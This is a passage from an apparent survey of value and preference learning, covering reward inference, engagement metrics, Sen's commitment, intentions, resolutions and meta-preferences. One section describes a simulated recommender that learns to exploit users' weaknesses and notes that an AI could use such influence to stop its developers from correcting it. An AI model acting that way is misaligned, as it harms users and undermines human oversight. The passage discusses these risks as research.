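Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that if the network could represent any planner, every reward function would fit the person's behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out the flipped explanation, that a competent person has the opposite goals and always fails at them, so they added one of two further assumptions. One was that the person is close to optimal, which they built in by pushing the network towards optimal planning. The other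 was that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, so it can learn her planner from those and use it to infer her rewards in the rest.

Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this harmed inference far more than the added flexibility helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better, even when the learner had known rewards to learn from. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need both data and built-in knowledge of human biases.

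That verdict is seven years old and depended partly on the networks of the time. Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as neural planners did. The supervised method that Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2025, described earlier, drops the inaccurate planner but keeps the second assumption, because it still needs examples where the rewards are known.

Biases can also help a learner that knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person chooses whether to risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell from her choice which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows she is an optimist can infer more about her values than it could if she were rational.

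### What engagement measures

Netflix first studied its customers' tastes through their DVD ratings, but later found that what they watched was more useful for its business (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*). Online platforms now commonly treat engagement, such as clicks and time spent, as evidence of what users want. But people can also engage more when they aren't getting what they want. In an experiment Gorman and Armstrong describe, some people clicked on more links because they couldn't find the information they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the search worse.

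Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform can harm its users even if it cares only about their welfare and not about profit. They compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and scrolls through a series of items. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens after any given item with probability 1 − q. Each item also means giving up W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, foreseeing how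 the impulsive self will behave.

On average, a user sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) more because she can't stop. The average net value of a visit to her reflective self is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, and a platform tries out changes to its feed:

| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
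| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 if she visits | −4 if she visits |

The second and third feeds both increase the average session from 11 items to 14, so a platform that measures only session length would rate them equally. But the second reduces the value of a visit from 4 to 1, while the third raises it to 5.5. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions keep getting longer until p passes about 0.83. A visit then has negative value for the user, and she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

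The conclusion that longer sessions can harm people depends on judging their welfare by the reflective self's preferences, a normative assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues make openly. In their model, longer sessions do mean happier users if p is zero, so engagement isn't always a bad measure. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect a little extra data to find out which kind of content they have, and point out that features such as autoplay will affect each kind differently.

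Evidence from a real feed suggests that the gap between engagement and stated preference exists in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They registered their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them.

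Milli and colleagues then explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the amount of angry, partisan and hostile content, but it also risked showing people more posts that matched their existing views. A user may sincerely ask for posts she agrees with and still think, on reflection, that she ought to hear from the other side. Milli and colleagues argue for balancing engagement and stated preferences, but a platform still has to decide how much weight to give each.

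### Learning weaknesses before values

A more accurate model of users' inner conflicts could help a platform serve them better, but it could also help the platform exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system with information only about people's values has to offer them something they value to achieve its goals, whereas one with information only about their irrationalities can only exploit them. They therefore think it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases first and then infer values from behaviour. This counts against methods like Shah and colleagues', which learned a person's planner before her rewards.

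They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender that shows each user one of 1,000 new videos a day and tries to get her to watch it to the end. The probability that she does so is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from her preferences, and Δ_p how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from the ones that work on her. Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, compared with 0 for doing something else. The tricks have no value to her.

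Suppose the recommender can show her one of two videos. She would enjoy the first, which has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6. The second is more manipulative, with Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0.05. She would finish the first 52% of the time and the second 78%. The recommender chooses the second, even though it is worth −10 to her and the first is worth 5.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender given both the users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and gave them an average reward of about −2.4. A recommender that always picked the video they would like best got them to finish about 46%, with an average reward of about +3.

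Systems that had to learn moved towards the same result, −2.4, from different starting points. One that already knew users' preferences did the least harm at first, but became more harmful as it discovered their weaknesses. Another started out knowing the weaknesses and did the most harm at first, then improved as it learned what users liked.

In this simulation, the order of learning affected how much harm users suffered along the way, but the recommender's goal determined their final state. The case for learning values first is stronger for an AI whose goals are still being developed. Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to find the right normative assumptions by trial and error. If the system learns how to influence people before that process is finished, it could use what it has learned to stop its developers from correcting it, a possibility the simulation doesn't test.

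### Answers that fit no single ranking

All these models assume that each person has a fixed set of values for the learner to find, even if part of her works against them, and that assumption can also be wrong. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time.

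The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their response to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Noisy rationality predicts this, because two patients with nearly equal scores are easy to confuse, but it does not predict that preferences will drift over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but some people changed much more than others.

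Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each participant's answers, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of this error is unavoidable, since no fixed rule can match someone who answers the same question in two ways. But the unstable group's models also tended to become less accurate as time passed after training.

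Deciding what an AI should do about the changes is harder. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would be a reason to give their later answers more weight, or they may have been tired, which would favour the earlier ones. Their choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner also needs to know people's reasons. The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over a few days, so the study offers little evidence about how doctors' views change, or how anyone's views change over years.

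Some assistants ask users fewer questions by having a language model estimate the answers. The user describes what she wants in ordinary language, the model estimates what she would pay for various options, and a program fits a utility function to the estimates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether one utility function could reproduce such answers in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $340 for another, and both cost $300. If the model is asked directly how much the second flight's price would have to change to make her indifferent between the two, its answer should be a $60 reduction.

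Ford and colleagues asked each of six language models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times to average out random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups, each with its own user description. For five of the models, no utility function fitted the answers in any group, and for the sixth, none fitted in four of the groups. The best available function was off by 2–6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19–45% for hotels. The test allowed any value for each item, so these failures don't come from a poor choice of formula, but it assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever item she buys.

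The two ways of asking about the same pair gave detectably different answers in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite options in only 2–13%. The models were therefore much less consistent about how strongly a user would prefer one option than about which she would prefer, although the wording of the question sometimes changed which option an assistant would choose. People are also inconsistent when they put prices on things, and Ford and colleagues did not ask any people their questions. Their audit does not show whether the models are any less consistent than the users they stand in for, or which of a model's conflicting answers a user would accept as her own.

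## Can one ranking express duties, promises and resolutions?

A woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and someone offers her a concert ticket for the same day. She would enjoy the concert much more, but she turns the ticket down and doesn't consider this a mistake or a lapse. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that standard economic theory misdescribes choices like hers.

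### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment as two ways concern for others can affect what someone does. A person feels sympathy if news of torture upsets her, so that the victims' suffering lowers her own welfare. She shows commitment if the news leaves her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

Economists can accommodate sympathy fairly easily by letting one person's welfare depend on another's. The woman might help her friend because she would feel better knowing the move had gone well. Commitment is harder to accommodate. In its narrow sense, it means choosing an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another she could have taken, so ending up worse off only because she misjudged the consequences doesn't count.

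Suppose the concert would add 10 to her welfare and helping would add 2. Guilt about breaking the promise would take 3 off the concert, leaving 7. If she helps anyway, she gives up 5 and acts from commitment. Now suppose guilt would take off 9, leaving 1. Helping is then better for her, but she may still be doing it because she promised and not to avoid the guilt. Sen's broader definition counts this as commitment if she would still help in some situation where helping was no longer best for her, for instance if she knew she would feel no guilt. Sen admits that this is hard to establish, even about oneself.

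Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. A tells B to choose, B takes the large one, and A complains. B asks which one A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. B would be right if A would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because A would then lose nothing. But A's anger suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners and minded having it. A would have made the same choice from either motive, so the evidence about his motive comes from his reaction.

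### From choice to welfare

An economist who uses people's choices to judge how well off they are infers their preferences from their choices, then their welfare from their preferences. Someone who acts from commitment chooses what she expects to be worse for her, so at least one of these inferences fails. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, quotes Sen's 1973 remark that "the rationale of the revealed preference approach lies in this assumption of revelation".

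Sen thinks the word "preference" obscures the difference between what a person chooses and what makes her better off, because economists use it for both. If utility is just a number attached to what she chooses, then any person whose choices are consistent maximises her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class warrior. Sen also complains that inferring preferences only from choices ignores other evidence.

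His example of commitment comes from Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, in which Richard Dudgeon is ready to hang in another man's place. The man's wife thinks Richard is acting out of sympathy for her husband or love for her, but Richard denies both. He says he had no motive and no interest, but could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's in. Anyone who inferred Richard's welfare from his choice would have to conclude that he expected to be better off hanged.

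The same mistake can arise whenever people share something scarce. Suppose two neighbours draw on one well during a drought, and each decides whether to save water or water the lawn. This is her welfare in each case, and his is the mirror image:

| | He saves water | He waters his lawn |
|---|---|---|
| She saves water | 3 | 0 |
| She waters her lawn | 4 | 1 |

She gains 1 by watering, whatever her neighbour does. If both follow their own interests, each gets 1, but if both save water, each gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people often reach the better result. Sen explained this by saying that people can set their own interests aside and act as if they were pursuing different ones. Suppose an observer knows that she expects her neighbour to save water, sees her save it too, and takes her choice as evidence of her welfare. Watering would have given her 4, so the observer would infer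 that saving is worth at least 4 to her, when it is worth 3, and would conclude that she sacrifices nothing by saving water in the drought.

Silva-Leander tries to rebuild revealed preference to include two kinds of motive, one based on a person's own utility and the other on reasons she shares with others in her group. Each observed choice then fits several combinations of the two. Without further information, he assumes that the motives are equally likely to lie behind a choice. This lets him calculate, but the assumption can't be derived from the choices themselves.

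Sen accepts that commitment plays little part in most private shopping, apart from the occasional boycott. He thinks it matters much more in voting, in working hard when nobody is checking, and in telling the truth about how much a public park is worth to you. He jokes that if people always gave whichever answer benefited them most, a man asked the way to the station would point to the post office and ask the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger would agree, planning to open the letter and look for valuables. An AI assistant could probably ignore commitment when ordering groceries, but not when managing someone's calendar or answering their messages.

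### The guest and the last apple

If the woman who keeps her promise always does so, her choices still fit a complete and transitive ordering with promise-keeping at the top, but that ordering doesn't measure her welfare. Some duties cause a further problem because they make choices depend on which other options are available.

Sen's example is a guest at a dinner table. When one apple is left in the fruit basket, she politely takes nothing. When two are left, she takes one. Let x stand for taking nothing, y for one apple and z for the other, and let C(S) be what she chooses from the menu S. Then

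C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

These choices violate contraction consistency, also known as Sen's condition α, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The guest takes apple y from the larger menu but leaves it when apple z is not on offer. She also violates the weak axiom, in the same way as the diner who switched from an apple to a banana when someone added a cherry.

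The guest's behaviour is reasonable, though, because with two apples in the basket she can take one and leave one for somebody else. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

### A ranking that already includes duty

The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers the best defence of a single ranking in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He treats preferences as total comparative evaluations, which cover everything a person considers relevant, including her duties as well as her enjoyment. On this view, the woman who helps her friend prefers to help, all things considered. Her promise helps determine her preferences, so it doesn't compete with them.

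Hausman doesn't claim that such a ranking measures welfare. A person's preferences are good evidence of what benefits her only when she is well informed and choosing with her own benefit in mind. So he and Sen largely agree about how choice can differ from welfare, but they disagree about whether to call the woman's choice "counter-preferential", as Sen does.

A fuller description of the options also lets one ranking fit the guest's choices. Suppose she ranks taking one of several apples first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. This ordering is complete and transitive, and it fits both her choices. They seemed to conflict only because y stood for both taking an apple when others were left and taking the last one.

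The earlier visitor, who stays for tea unless his host also offers cocaine, can be treated in much the same way. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, give him four outcomes, ranked from best to worst: tea in a house he presumes to be free of cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine himself. He keeps this ranking whether or not the host offers cocaine. When the host offers only tea, accepting could lead to the first outcome or the third, and he is willing to take that chance. When the host also offers cocaine, he knows that tea would mean the third, so he would rather be at home.

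Bossert and Suzumura instead leave the apple example's options as they are and add a norm, which is a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option forbidden on that menu. The guest's norm has one pair, which forbids taking the apple y when the menu is {x, y}, where x is taking nothing. A ranking fits her choices if each option she chooses is allowed and ranks at least as high as every other allowed option on the menu. When only one apple is left, she is only allowed to take nothing, so she can rank an apple above nothing and still leave it.

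They prove exactly which choices fit a complete and transitive ordering once the norm is given. If the norm forbids nothing, their condition becomes the ordinary one. So the polite guest's choices can still fit an ordering, as long as someone can say what her norm is.

### What redescription costs

If nobody supplies the norm, a learner has to infer one, and it can always find one that fits. Bossert and Suzumura allow any norm that leaves at least one option open on each menu, so the norm can forbid everything the person did not choose from that menu. If she is also assumed to be indifferent between all options, whatever she chose is allowed and at least as good as anything else allowed. This works for any record with one set of choices per menu, even if she chose at random.

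Unlimited redescription has the same effect. If an apple at 9:00 counts as a different option from an apple at 9:01, no two choices ever involve the same options, so they can't contradict each other. The theory then fits every possible choice, so it doesn't predict what she will do next. This resembles the degenerate explanations Armstrong and Mindermann found, such as the planner that produces her behaviour whatever the rewards.

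Separately, Silva-Leander argues that if "preference" covers everything a person might want, whether for religious, moral or pathological reasons, it becomes another word for behaviour and is no longer a useful guide to what is good for that person.

Hausman can limit redescription by saying that the right description of an option reflects what the person herself considers relevant. That is a good answer to Sen, but a learner with data only on her choices lacks that information.

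Another solution is to restrict which descriptions are allowed. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one of them to the other. Taking the last apple differs from taking one of two, because it leaves none for anyone else. The exact minute at which someone takes the apple usually makes no such difference. Broome's rule lets the theory make predictions again, but someone has to decide what it is rational to care about before drawing conclusions from the choices. That decision is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be inferred from behaviour.

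### When the situation is new

In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura also discuss, a reader would happily pick the government's newspaper from a full rack. When the government bans all the others, he refuses to buy it, as a protest. A learner could explain both his refusal and the guest's with the single feature "the only one left", and this would fit all its data.

Suppose the guest is now eating alone, and the other papers are missing only because they sold out. The guest can take the last apple without depriving anybody, and the reader has nothing to protest. The learner still predicts that both will decline, because it has learned which feature of the menu goes with declining but not why that feature mattered.

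Economists have made a similar error. Baigent and Gaertner tried to capture the guest's manners with a rule that she takes her second favourite unless several options tie for first. Bossert and Suzumura object that the rule makes no sense if the basket holds one apple and one orange. A guest who prefers apples has no reason to take the orange, because everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

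The problem is worse when an assistant has to act. A woman visits an elderly neighbour every Sunday, as she promised him she would. She may enjoy the visits, want him to be less lonely, or feel bound by the promise. Each explanation gives a ranking that fits every past Sunday. Then a friend invites her to a Sunday lunch that she would enjoy, though less than she would enjoy a visit if she is going for pleasure. The assistant has to decide whether to accept for her:

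| Why she visits | He has found other company but holds her to her promise | He is still lonely but has released her from it |
|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it | Decline the lunch | Decline the lunch |
| She wants him to be less lonely | Accept | Decline |
| She promised | Decline | Accept |

If the assistant guesses wrongly, she may break her word or give up her lunch for nothing. The assistant could learn from what she does when his circumstances change, as in the earlier results about learning from several environments. But it needs an answer the first time they change, and situations can differ in many ways at once. If each of 20 features might or might not matter to her, there are more than a million possible combinations.

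An assistant built on a language model would be trained on a lot of text about taking the last apple and keeping promises, so it would start with sensible guesses. These would help with norms that most people share, but the assistant couldn't work out from its training what this woman promised or whether she would consider herself released from the promise.

An AI system could ask a woman why she visits her neighbour. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) sketches an interview for finding out why people do things. One question is whether the person would be glad to have a clone do the activity for her. If the woman visits only to give her neighbour company, a clone would do just as well. If she thinks visiting is part of being a good neighbour, she would want to go herself.

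Edelman also looks at how people come to have the options they choose from. He imagines Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she would probably have considered many, whereas if she was desperate for money to feed her children, she would have considered little except jobs. Edelman would count her choice as an expression of her values only if she was looking for ways to take responsibility. He concedes that answering questions about how one's options arose takes more introspection and eloquence than choosing does, and that the answers are harder to verify. He also doesn't claim that anyone could interview people this way on the scale recommender systems would need.

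### Why people stick to a plan

People bind themselves by deciding what to do, as well as by making promises to others. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a state of mind that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. If I merely want to go to the bookshop, I can still weigh this against everything else I want, but if I intend to go, I treat the question as settled, work out how to get there, and rule out plans that would get in the way.

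Intentions also resist reconsideration. Bratman argues that this is useful because people don't have time to rethink everything at every moment, and because they need to be able to rely on what they and others will do later.

Bratman imagines a driver with two equally attractive bookshops on his way home. They tie in his ranking, so he has to settle on one. Suppose both are ten minutes away and he sets off for shop A. Halfway there, he hears about roadworks that leave A six minutes away and B five. He would turn round if he always took the best option from where he was, but if he has formed an intention to go to A, he may carry on because saving a minute isn't worth reconsidering.

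A learner that assumes noisy rationality could conclude from this that he prefers A by at least the value of a minute of his time. If it often sees him carry on, it will become confident in that conclusion. It may then recommend A on days when he hasn't set off for either shop and doesn't care which one he visits.

Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond Desire*, tested whether people behave like this. In four experiments, participants played on-screen navigation games with two equally desirable destinations. The researchers compared their routes with those of a model that pursued only expected reward, and found three differences:

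- When an unexpected drift pushed people off course and made their original destination the worse choice, they tended to keep heading for it.
- They avoided paths that kept several futures open and chose ones that committed them to a single future.
- They committed themselves to a distant future before they had reached the nearer one.

The model showed none of these patterns. This is good evidence that people's routes reflect more than the value of the destinations and the distance to them. People are also unlikely to have stuck with one destination because they liked it better, since the destinations were equally attractive.

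The experiments don't rule out a reward function that fits people's behaviour. The model could replan at every step without penalty, whereas people can't. Cheng and colleagues suggest that intentions may reduce how much computation people have to do and make their actions easier for others to predict. A model with a penalty for replanning, or a reward for being predictable, might also persist. That would be another redescription of the behaviour, but a testable one. For example, if people persist because replanning takes effort, they should switch more readily when a display works out the better route for them.

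The stakes were also low, and nothing in the games tempted participants to abandon their goal, so persisting towards a square on a screen is quite different from keeping a resolution to stop smoking.

### Resolutions and weakness of will

Resolutions are intentions that people form to resist later inclinations. Richard Holton bases his account of weakness of will on them in *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999). For Holton, a person is weak-willed if she gives up a resolution too readily, under pressure from the inclinations she formed it to resist. Davidson instead understood weakness of will as acting against one's better judgement.

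The smoker can be weak-willed in Holton's sense without acting against her judgement. Suppose she resolves on Sunday to stop smoking. On Wednesday she has a craving at the shop counter, and persuades herself that another week will make no difference and that buying a packet is best. When she buys it, she is doing what she judges best at that moment, but she is also abandoning her resolution because of the kind of craving it was meant to help her resist.

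Conversely, if she had thought for years that she ought to quit but had never resolved to, every packet would go against her judgement without breaking any resolution.

A learner that looks only for her current better judgement would misinterpret what happened on Wednesday, because it would treat her change of mind as evidence about her values. Adding the resolution to the description of her options wouldn't fix this. She would then be choosing between keeping her resolution and breaking it, and the learner would take her purchase as evidence that she prefers to break it.

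The resolute agent in Skalse and Abate's work comes closer to a person keeping a resolution, since it sticks to the preferences it started with. But a sensible person will sometimes reconsider. If the smoker's doctor asked her to wait a fortnight while she got used to a new medicine, putting off her resolution would be reasonable, and Holton would not call it weakness of will. The learner needs to know which reasons justify giving up a resolution, and a record of when she kept or broke earlier ones doesn't contain those reasons.

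An assistant that heard her make the resolution on Sunday could ask on Wednesday what had changed. If she says only that she wants a cigarette, that isn't a new reason, because she foresaw the craving on Sunday and resolved not to act on it. If she mentions the doctor, she has a reason she didn't have before. The assistant would also have to judge whether the resolution was worth keeping. Emily, the unhappy chemist, could have resolved to ignore her restlessness and finish her doctorate, and with a strong will she would have stayed in the laboratory for years.

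## How can a machine learn what people want to want?

On one account, the smoker has a craving, acts on it, and would rather not have it. This wish differs from a broken resolution, because she may never have resolved to quit. It also differs from weakness of will, because locking away her cigarettes could stop her smoking but would still leave her with the craving.

Her wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, act on, or let others influence. To help her with it, an assistant needs a way to find out that she has it and a reason to give it weight.

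### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of wanting to want something in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. His example of a second-order desire without a volition is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

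Frankfurt compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, but his craving is stronger. The willing addict is content with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The wanton has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. All three could take the same doses at the same times. An observer might only be able to tell them apart if something changed, such as a doctor offering them a cure.

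Richard Jeffrey brought these ideas into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). In his theory, people rank propositions, which are statements that could be true or false, including some about their own preferences. The smoker can rank "I smoke" above "I abstain" and also rank "I prefer abstaining" above "I prefer smoking". These are four different statements, so a single complete and transitive ordering can contain them all.

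A single preference ordering can include meta-preferences if it ranks a person's possible states of mind as well as her actions. A smoker's purchases only show how she ranks smoking and abstaining. An AI assistant would learn more by offering her a pill that removed the craving. If she took it, she might have a second-order preference not to want cigarettes, or she might only be worried about her health. If she still wanted the pill when offered a lifetime's supply of harmless cigarettes, health would no longer explain her choice. Nobody can run that experiment, and even if they could, she might want the pill simply because she finds the craving unpleasant.

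### Sen's ranking of rankings

In "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen suggested that people can rank whole preference orderings as well as outcomes. He called this a meta-ranking. The two neighbours who share a well show how it works. Each gets 3 if both save water, 1 if both water their lawns, and 4 for watering while the other saves. Here are three ways in which the woman might rank the four outcomes:

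| Her ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Only she waters | Both save | Both water | Only she saves |
| Conditional | Both save | Only she waters | Both water | Only she saves |
| Cooperative | Both save | Only she saves | Only she waters | Both water |

If both neighbours act on selfish rankings, they both water, and each gets 1. If both act on cooperative rankings, they both save, and each gets 3. Conditional rankings also lead both to save, provided each trusts the other to do so.

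Suppose both neighbours have selfish rankings. Each can still think it best to have the cooperative ranking, then the conditional one, then the selfish one. If both lived by these meta-rankings, each would be better off even by the selfish ranking. But the meta-rankings express a moral view about what ought to motivate each neighbour, rather than self-interest. A purely selfish woman would most like her neighbour to become cooperative while she herself stayed selfish, because she would then get 4.

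An observer can't tell from a person's behaviour which preferences she wants to have. If she saves water, she may have a cooperative preference ranking, or she may have a selfish one and act as if she didn't. If she waters her lawn, she may still wish she were more cooperative.

### Inferring meta-preferences from agreement

Silva-Leander concludes that one person's choices can't reveal her meta-preferences, but argues that agreement among many people can. His method takes as input the choices of a group. He assumes that self-centred preferences vary from person to person, and he defines meta-preferences as ones that members of a group share when they look beyond their own circumstances. Besides treating these two motives as equally likely to lie behind a choice, he makes four assumptions:

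- Someone who chooses one option over another has no strong preference for the one she turned down.
- Every choice comes from self-centred preferences, meta-preferences or both.
- The probability that a choice comes from self-centred preferences is the same for everyone.
- One person's self-centred motives are independent of another's.

He proves from these that adding people to a group that agrees never lowers the probability that a shared meta-preference lies behind the agreement. As the group grows without limit, the probability approaches one. Suppose ten people all vote for a new park, and each person's own interests favour the park with a probability of one half. Self-interest alone would make all ten favour it only about one time in 1,000, so they probably had some other reason.

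Silva-Leander gives agreements more moral authority when they include more people. He argues that a budget passed by an elected parliament is a better guide to the relative importance of different goods than market prices, because shoppers never have to reach agreement with anyone. He accepts the awkward implication that, given comparable political systems, the decisions of a large democracy such as India would automatically outweigh those of almost any other country.

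The weak point is the independence assumption. Millions of smokers make the same choice every day because nicotine affects them all in much the same way, yet the method would count this as strong evidence of a shared meta-preference for smoking. People can also agree because they had the same upbringing or because someone put pressure on them. Silva-Leander assumes that the people who agree are well informed and that nobody has coerced or deceived them, but he concedes that these conditions may never hold. Even if they did, the method could only find meta-preferences that a group shares, so it would not help an assistant learn one smoker's private wish.

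### Letting meta-preferences settle conflicts

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong points out that people put off tasks they would rather get done and hold prejudices they would rather not have. He proposes that an AI start with a person's revealed preferences and correct them for bias, counting something as a bias only if the person agrees at some level that it is one. The corrections come from the person's meta-preferences. Some are against an influence on her decisions, such as prejudice or worry. Others are about how she wants to decide, for instance by sticking to her plans.

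These wishes can conflict. Many people don't want their choice between two desserts to depend on a third that they won't take. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks this rule, and she would stand by her choice. Armstrong gives her a third-order preference that lets politeness override the rule. In his model, higher-order preferences always override lower-order ones. He allows only two orders above the second, because an endless series might never produce a final answer.

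Armstrong later turned this idea into a broader plan, the subject of Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The AI first collects partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her own mental models, such as between an imagined evening with a cigarette and one without. It weights these and combines them into one utility function, using her meta-preferences to adjust the weights and guide the process. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete.

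Suppose the smoker's desire for relief counts 3 in favour of buying and her concern for her health counts 2 against, so buying wins by 1. If her wish to be rid of the craving halves the weight of relief, buying loses by 0.5. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, buying still wins by 0.25. The result depends on the size of the reduction, which a wish not to have a craving doesn't determine. Armstrong acknowledged in his earlier post that it was unclear how to weigh preferences against meta-preferences, which is why he let the higher-order preference override the lower one.

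The plan produces a single ordering, but the AI constructs it instead of finding it in the person's head. Two AIs that weight the same partial preferences by different rules could construct different orderings. Choosing between the rules requires another normative assumption that behaviour cannot supply.

### Asking people to reflect

A more direct method is to ask people what they care about and help them think about it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They used three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot, including a request for advice about an abortion. Each participant talked to a chatbot about what mattered in answering the question, and the chatbot summarised the result as a "values card". Participants then judged which value in a pair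 of cards was wiser in that situation. These judgements form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that people consider wiser.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair. Many also said they finished with a better idea of what was important to them. These results are good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the cards captured lasting values, because people may readily approve a fluent summary of what they have just said.

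Judging which of two values is wiser is much closer to Sen's meta-ranking than choosing what to buy. But combining many people's judgements may not produce an ordering. Suppose a third of participants rank three values A, B, C from wisest to least wise, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds judge A wiser than B, two thirds judge B wiser than C, and two thirds judge C wiser than A.

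*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) avoids this problem by building a separate reward model for each person. In its first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved "respectfully" while picking apples near other workers' orchards. Each participant saw a few varied examples and explained her judgments. A language model then suggested features she might be relying on and others she might consider, and she could revise her answers. Next, the system asked her about the case where its prediction was least certain. Finally, a language model judged new cases using the whole conversation as input.

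A second study used the same method with nine people and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should put at risk. The table shows how often each method matched participants' own judgements. The farming figures average the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score about 50% in both studies.

| Method | Farming | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue, with 4 or 6 examples | 68% | 65% |
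| The same kind of examples without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of one person's answers | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 answers from everyone | 48% | 77% |

The reflective method did better than all the alternatives in the farming study, where people disagreed more. In the car study, where they agreed more, simple networks with more data did much better. Adding the dialogue improved accuracy in both studies, though the improvement in the car study could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and the same method might be more accurate with today's far more capable models.

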